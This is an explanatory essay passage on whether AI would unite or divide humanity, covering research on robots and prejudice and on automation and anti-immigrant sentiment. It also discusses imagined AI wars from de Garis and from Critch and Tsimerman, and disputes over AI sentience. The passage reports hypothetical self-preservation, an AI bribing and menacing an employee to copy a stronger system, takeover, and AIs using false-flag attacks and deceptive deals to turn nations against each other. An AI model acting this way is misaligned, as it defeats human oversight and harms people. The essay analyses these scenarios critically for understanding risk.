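Machines might change how people see each other long before any such crisis. In the film *Independence Day*, an alien attack unites the peoples of the Earth. *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced* (Jackson, Gray and Castelo, 2020) suggests that robot workers might have a similar effect. The differences between Christians and Muslims may look smaller when both are compared with robots.

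*Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (2020) reports six studies with about 3,000 participants. In the second study, 323 people read an article saying either that robots were taking over more jobs or that this was largely a myth. They also said which of four groups, such as immigrants or people of another religion, they would not want as neighbours. Those who read that robots were taking over more jobs objected to 0.38 groups on average, compared with 0.59 for those who read that this was largely a myth.

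In the fourth study, 729 people imagined they were the treasurer of a future community and gave workers bonuses of around $100. Black workers got $4.67 less than White workers on average when all the workers were human, but only $1.29 less when some were robots. In the sixth study, reminders of robots made people feel closer to humanity as a whole, which seemed to explain much of why they viewed other groups more favourably.

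Across all the studies, the average effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation, so a typical person who had been thinking about robots was less prejudiced than roughly 60% of those who had not. But the fifth study, with 583 people, found no overall effect on prejudice, and several of the other results were only just statistically significant.

Some of the study designs also favoured the theory. In the third study, 599 people rated members of other groups as possible doctors, politicians or in-laws. These ratings were nearly 8 points higher out of 100 when people also rated a robot for the same roles, but an immigrant doctor may just have seemed better in comparison with a robot doctor. Participants did not rate their own group, so the study can't show whether the gap between groups had closed.

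Jackson and colleagues also report evidence against their own optimism. In data covering 37 countries and 42 years, they found that prejudice increased more in the countries that automated fastest, partly because unemployment rose.

### Or does it make people look for a scapegoat?

Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, which reports 12 studies with 31,581 participants. Seven of the studies used American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017. People who thought automation was bad for workers also tended to view immigrants more negatively, even after the researchers controlled for political ideology and other worries about jobs.

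The last study was an experiment in which participants decided whom a company should lay off. They chose a larger percentage of immigrants when new technology was replacing workers than when the company was just restructuring, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears*. The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than the surveys, where some third factor may lead the same people to worry about both machines and foreigners.

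Other surveys find a similar pattern, including Nicole Wu's American study mentioned earlier, *Misattributed blame* (2021). *Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks* (Buzzelli, 2023) concludes from data on six advanced economies that people who lose out from automation wrongly blame migrants. But telling people about automation may change little. In three studies described in Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang gave people evidence that machines threatened jobs more than immigration or trade did, and their views on immigration and trade stayed the same.

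The closest thing to a replication of the optimistic result comes from China. *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025) describes eight studies of how robots affect people's willingness to help others. In one, 400 people read news articles modelled on those in the American study. Each then thought of one person from their own group or from an outside group. Those who read that robots were a real threat were less willing to help the outsider, scoring 3.76 on a seven-point scale against 4.26 for the rest. Their willingness to help someone from their own group did not change.

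That difference is about 0.29 standard deviations, roughly as large as the American effect but in the opposite direction. In another of the studies, Xu and colleagues asked 161 students to write encouraging letters to poor children. Students who had just described the threat from robots wrote about 72 characters on average, compared with 121 for those who had described robots helping people. Letter lengths varied so much that this result, too, was barely statistically significant.

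The two sets of experiments measure slightly different things, since a person can be less prejudiced against a group without wanting to help a stranger. Xu and colleagues suggest that noticing robots may bring people together, while feeling threatened by them drives people apart. This might explain why the results differ, but the article in the American study also said that robots were taking people's jobs. Neither team tested people in real danger. The results suggest that a threat from machines has no reliable effect on how humans treat each other, and that people who think they are competing for fewer jobs may blame nearby outsiders.

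### A war between builders and opponents

People could also fight each other over AI itself. The computer scientist Hugo de Garis predicted this in *The Artilect War* (2005), where an "artilect" is a godlike artificial intellect. He expected humanity to divide into Cosmists, who want to build such machines almost as a religious duty, and Terrans, who think the machines might exterminate humanity. In his scenario, Terrans decide to attack before the machines exist, and Cosmists anticipate the attack. He predicted that the resulting war would kill billions later this century.

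The argument follows the logic of preventive war. Terrans would soon lose the power to stop the project, and Cosmists could not easily prove that they had abandoned it. A few people have already attacked AI companies, apparently out of the same fear.

Fear of extinction can also make an enormous war look reasonable. Suppose a Terran thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence would kill all eight billion people, or 1.6 billion deaths on average. A war that killed one billion would seem worth fighting if it were certain to remove that risk. But wars rarely bring such certainty. If builders in other countries carried on and the war only halved the risk, it would save 0.8 billion lives on average while killing one billion people.

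De Garis also gives too little weight to compromise. People who disagree about whether to build superintelligence can still bargain over when to build it, how to test it and who should control it. A Cosmist who expects the machines to last for billions of years would lose very little by waiting another fifty. De Garis estimated the number of dead partly by extrapolating from the rising death tolls of past wars, but those tolls have not risen steadily.

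De Garis's two camps would also struggle to form armies. Opponents of AI live in the same towns as its supporters and often use it, and in the United States they belong to both parties. Such a war seems more likely if whole countries took sides, with one banning superintelligence and another building it. The country with the ban could have the army that the Terrans lack, but it would also have diplomats and something to trade.

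### A war over accepting AI rule

In another imagined war, people fight over whether to obey an AI that already exists. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe several ways AI might lead to the death of all or almost all humans. They wrote these stories to answer people who ask how this could happen, and they do not present any as inevitable.

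In one story, companies keep their most general AI systems in closed facilities, while simpler systems operate freely. A social media AI, worried that people might switch it off, uses a bag of cash and a slightly menacing robot to persuade an employee to copy the code of a more powerful system. The two AIs then announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. Somewhere between a few percent and half of humanity accepts them as a government, and these people fight a world war against everyone else. The AIs' side wins. The survivors live pleasantly until the AIs no longer need them and kill them for raw materials.

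The part about human allies has good precedents in Tlaxcala and Thebes. Some people would join the AIs because they expected them to win, and others because they hated their government. The story is less convincing about how the war starts. An AI that worried about its survival would take a great risk by announcing itself, and might do better to keep working through the humans who already trusted it. The story also requires every safeguard to fail in the right order. Critch and Tsimerman give no probability for this, so the story shows only that such a war is conceivable.

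In a different story, robotics companies fight their own governments. As the companies build robots that can defend them, employees become more loyal to their employers than to their countries, and those who disagree resign. The left and right take opposite sides in the dispute, which stops parliaments from passing any law. One company then attacks a foreign government without permission, and its own government sends troops against it. This war is easier to imagine than one between scattered supporters and opponents of AI, because each side has its own organisation and forces.

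### Can AI suffer?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch has warned of a social rupture between people who believe AI can feel and people who don't. The believers would think the others were cruelly exploiting conscious beings, and would themselves be thought deluded about a piece of software. Birch did not predict that this would lead to war.

People already disagree about whether AI is sentient, meaning able to have feelings, and whether it should have legal rights. In a 2023 American survey by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, one in five adults said that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Scientists have no agreed test for sentience in AI, and what an AI says about its own feelings is weak evidence, because its makers can train it to claim feelings or to deny them.

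People have lived with a similar disagreement about animals for a long time. Humans kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, and some people regard this as one of the worst crimes in history. A few have broken into farms and laboratories, but nobody has started a war over it.

Slavery is a more worrying comparison. Enslaved people escaped, wrote books and gave speeches, and the northern states' refusal to return those who fled helped lead to the American Civil War. AI could plead its own case too. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, many robots argue fervently for their own rights because someone has trained or asked them to, and some countries ban the ownership of intelligent robots as a form of slavery. If one country treated a runaway AI as a refugee and another treated it as stolen property or a dangerous weapon, neither could easily back down. A lot of money would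 also depend on the AI's legal status, as it did with slavery.

But the slave states had their own governments, militias and territory before the war began. People who disagree about AI's feelings have none of these. Countries could also reach partial agreements, such as a ban on training AI to beg for its life, without agreeing on whether AI is alive.

### An enemy, an ally or a tool?

Humans would be most likely to unite against an AI that was openly hostile, belonged to nobody and had nothing to offer, so that no government could hope to gain by siding with it. The danger would also have to last long enough for people to organise, and the AI could not be so strong that resistance was hopeless. At Robbers Cave, the boys made peace only after they had to solve several problems together.

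A capable AI would have good reason to avoid looking like a common enemy. It could offer medicines to one country and weapons to another, and tell each that its neighbour had already accepted. So the AI most likely to unite humanity is one that attacks openly before it is strong enough to win, which would also make it the easiest to defeat.

People might not know whom they were fighting. In 2018 Russian military hackers attacked the computers of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software disguised to look North Korean. An AI could do the same to set two countries against each other. A government that lost control of its own AI might also stay silent out of embarrassment, and a rival might take the damage for a deliberate attack. The channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in 2026 could help, if officials were willing to use it to admit a mistake.

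The strongest AI systems now belong to rival companies in rival countries, which makes division more likely. Each government sees the others' AI as a threat and its own as protection. If one system attacked its owners, they might defend themselves with another, so each side in such a war could include both humans and machines.

The fight against smallpox shows how far rivals can cooperate against a shared threat. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American, Donald Henderson, led the effort from 1967, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. The virus was a nearly perfect common enemy, since it killed people on both sides and neither side could make a deal with it. Even so, the Soviet Union secretly produced tonnes of it as a weapon, according to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet germ weapons programme.
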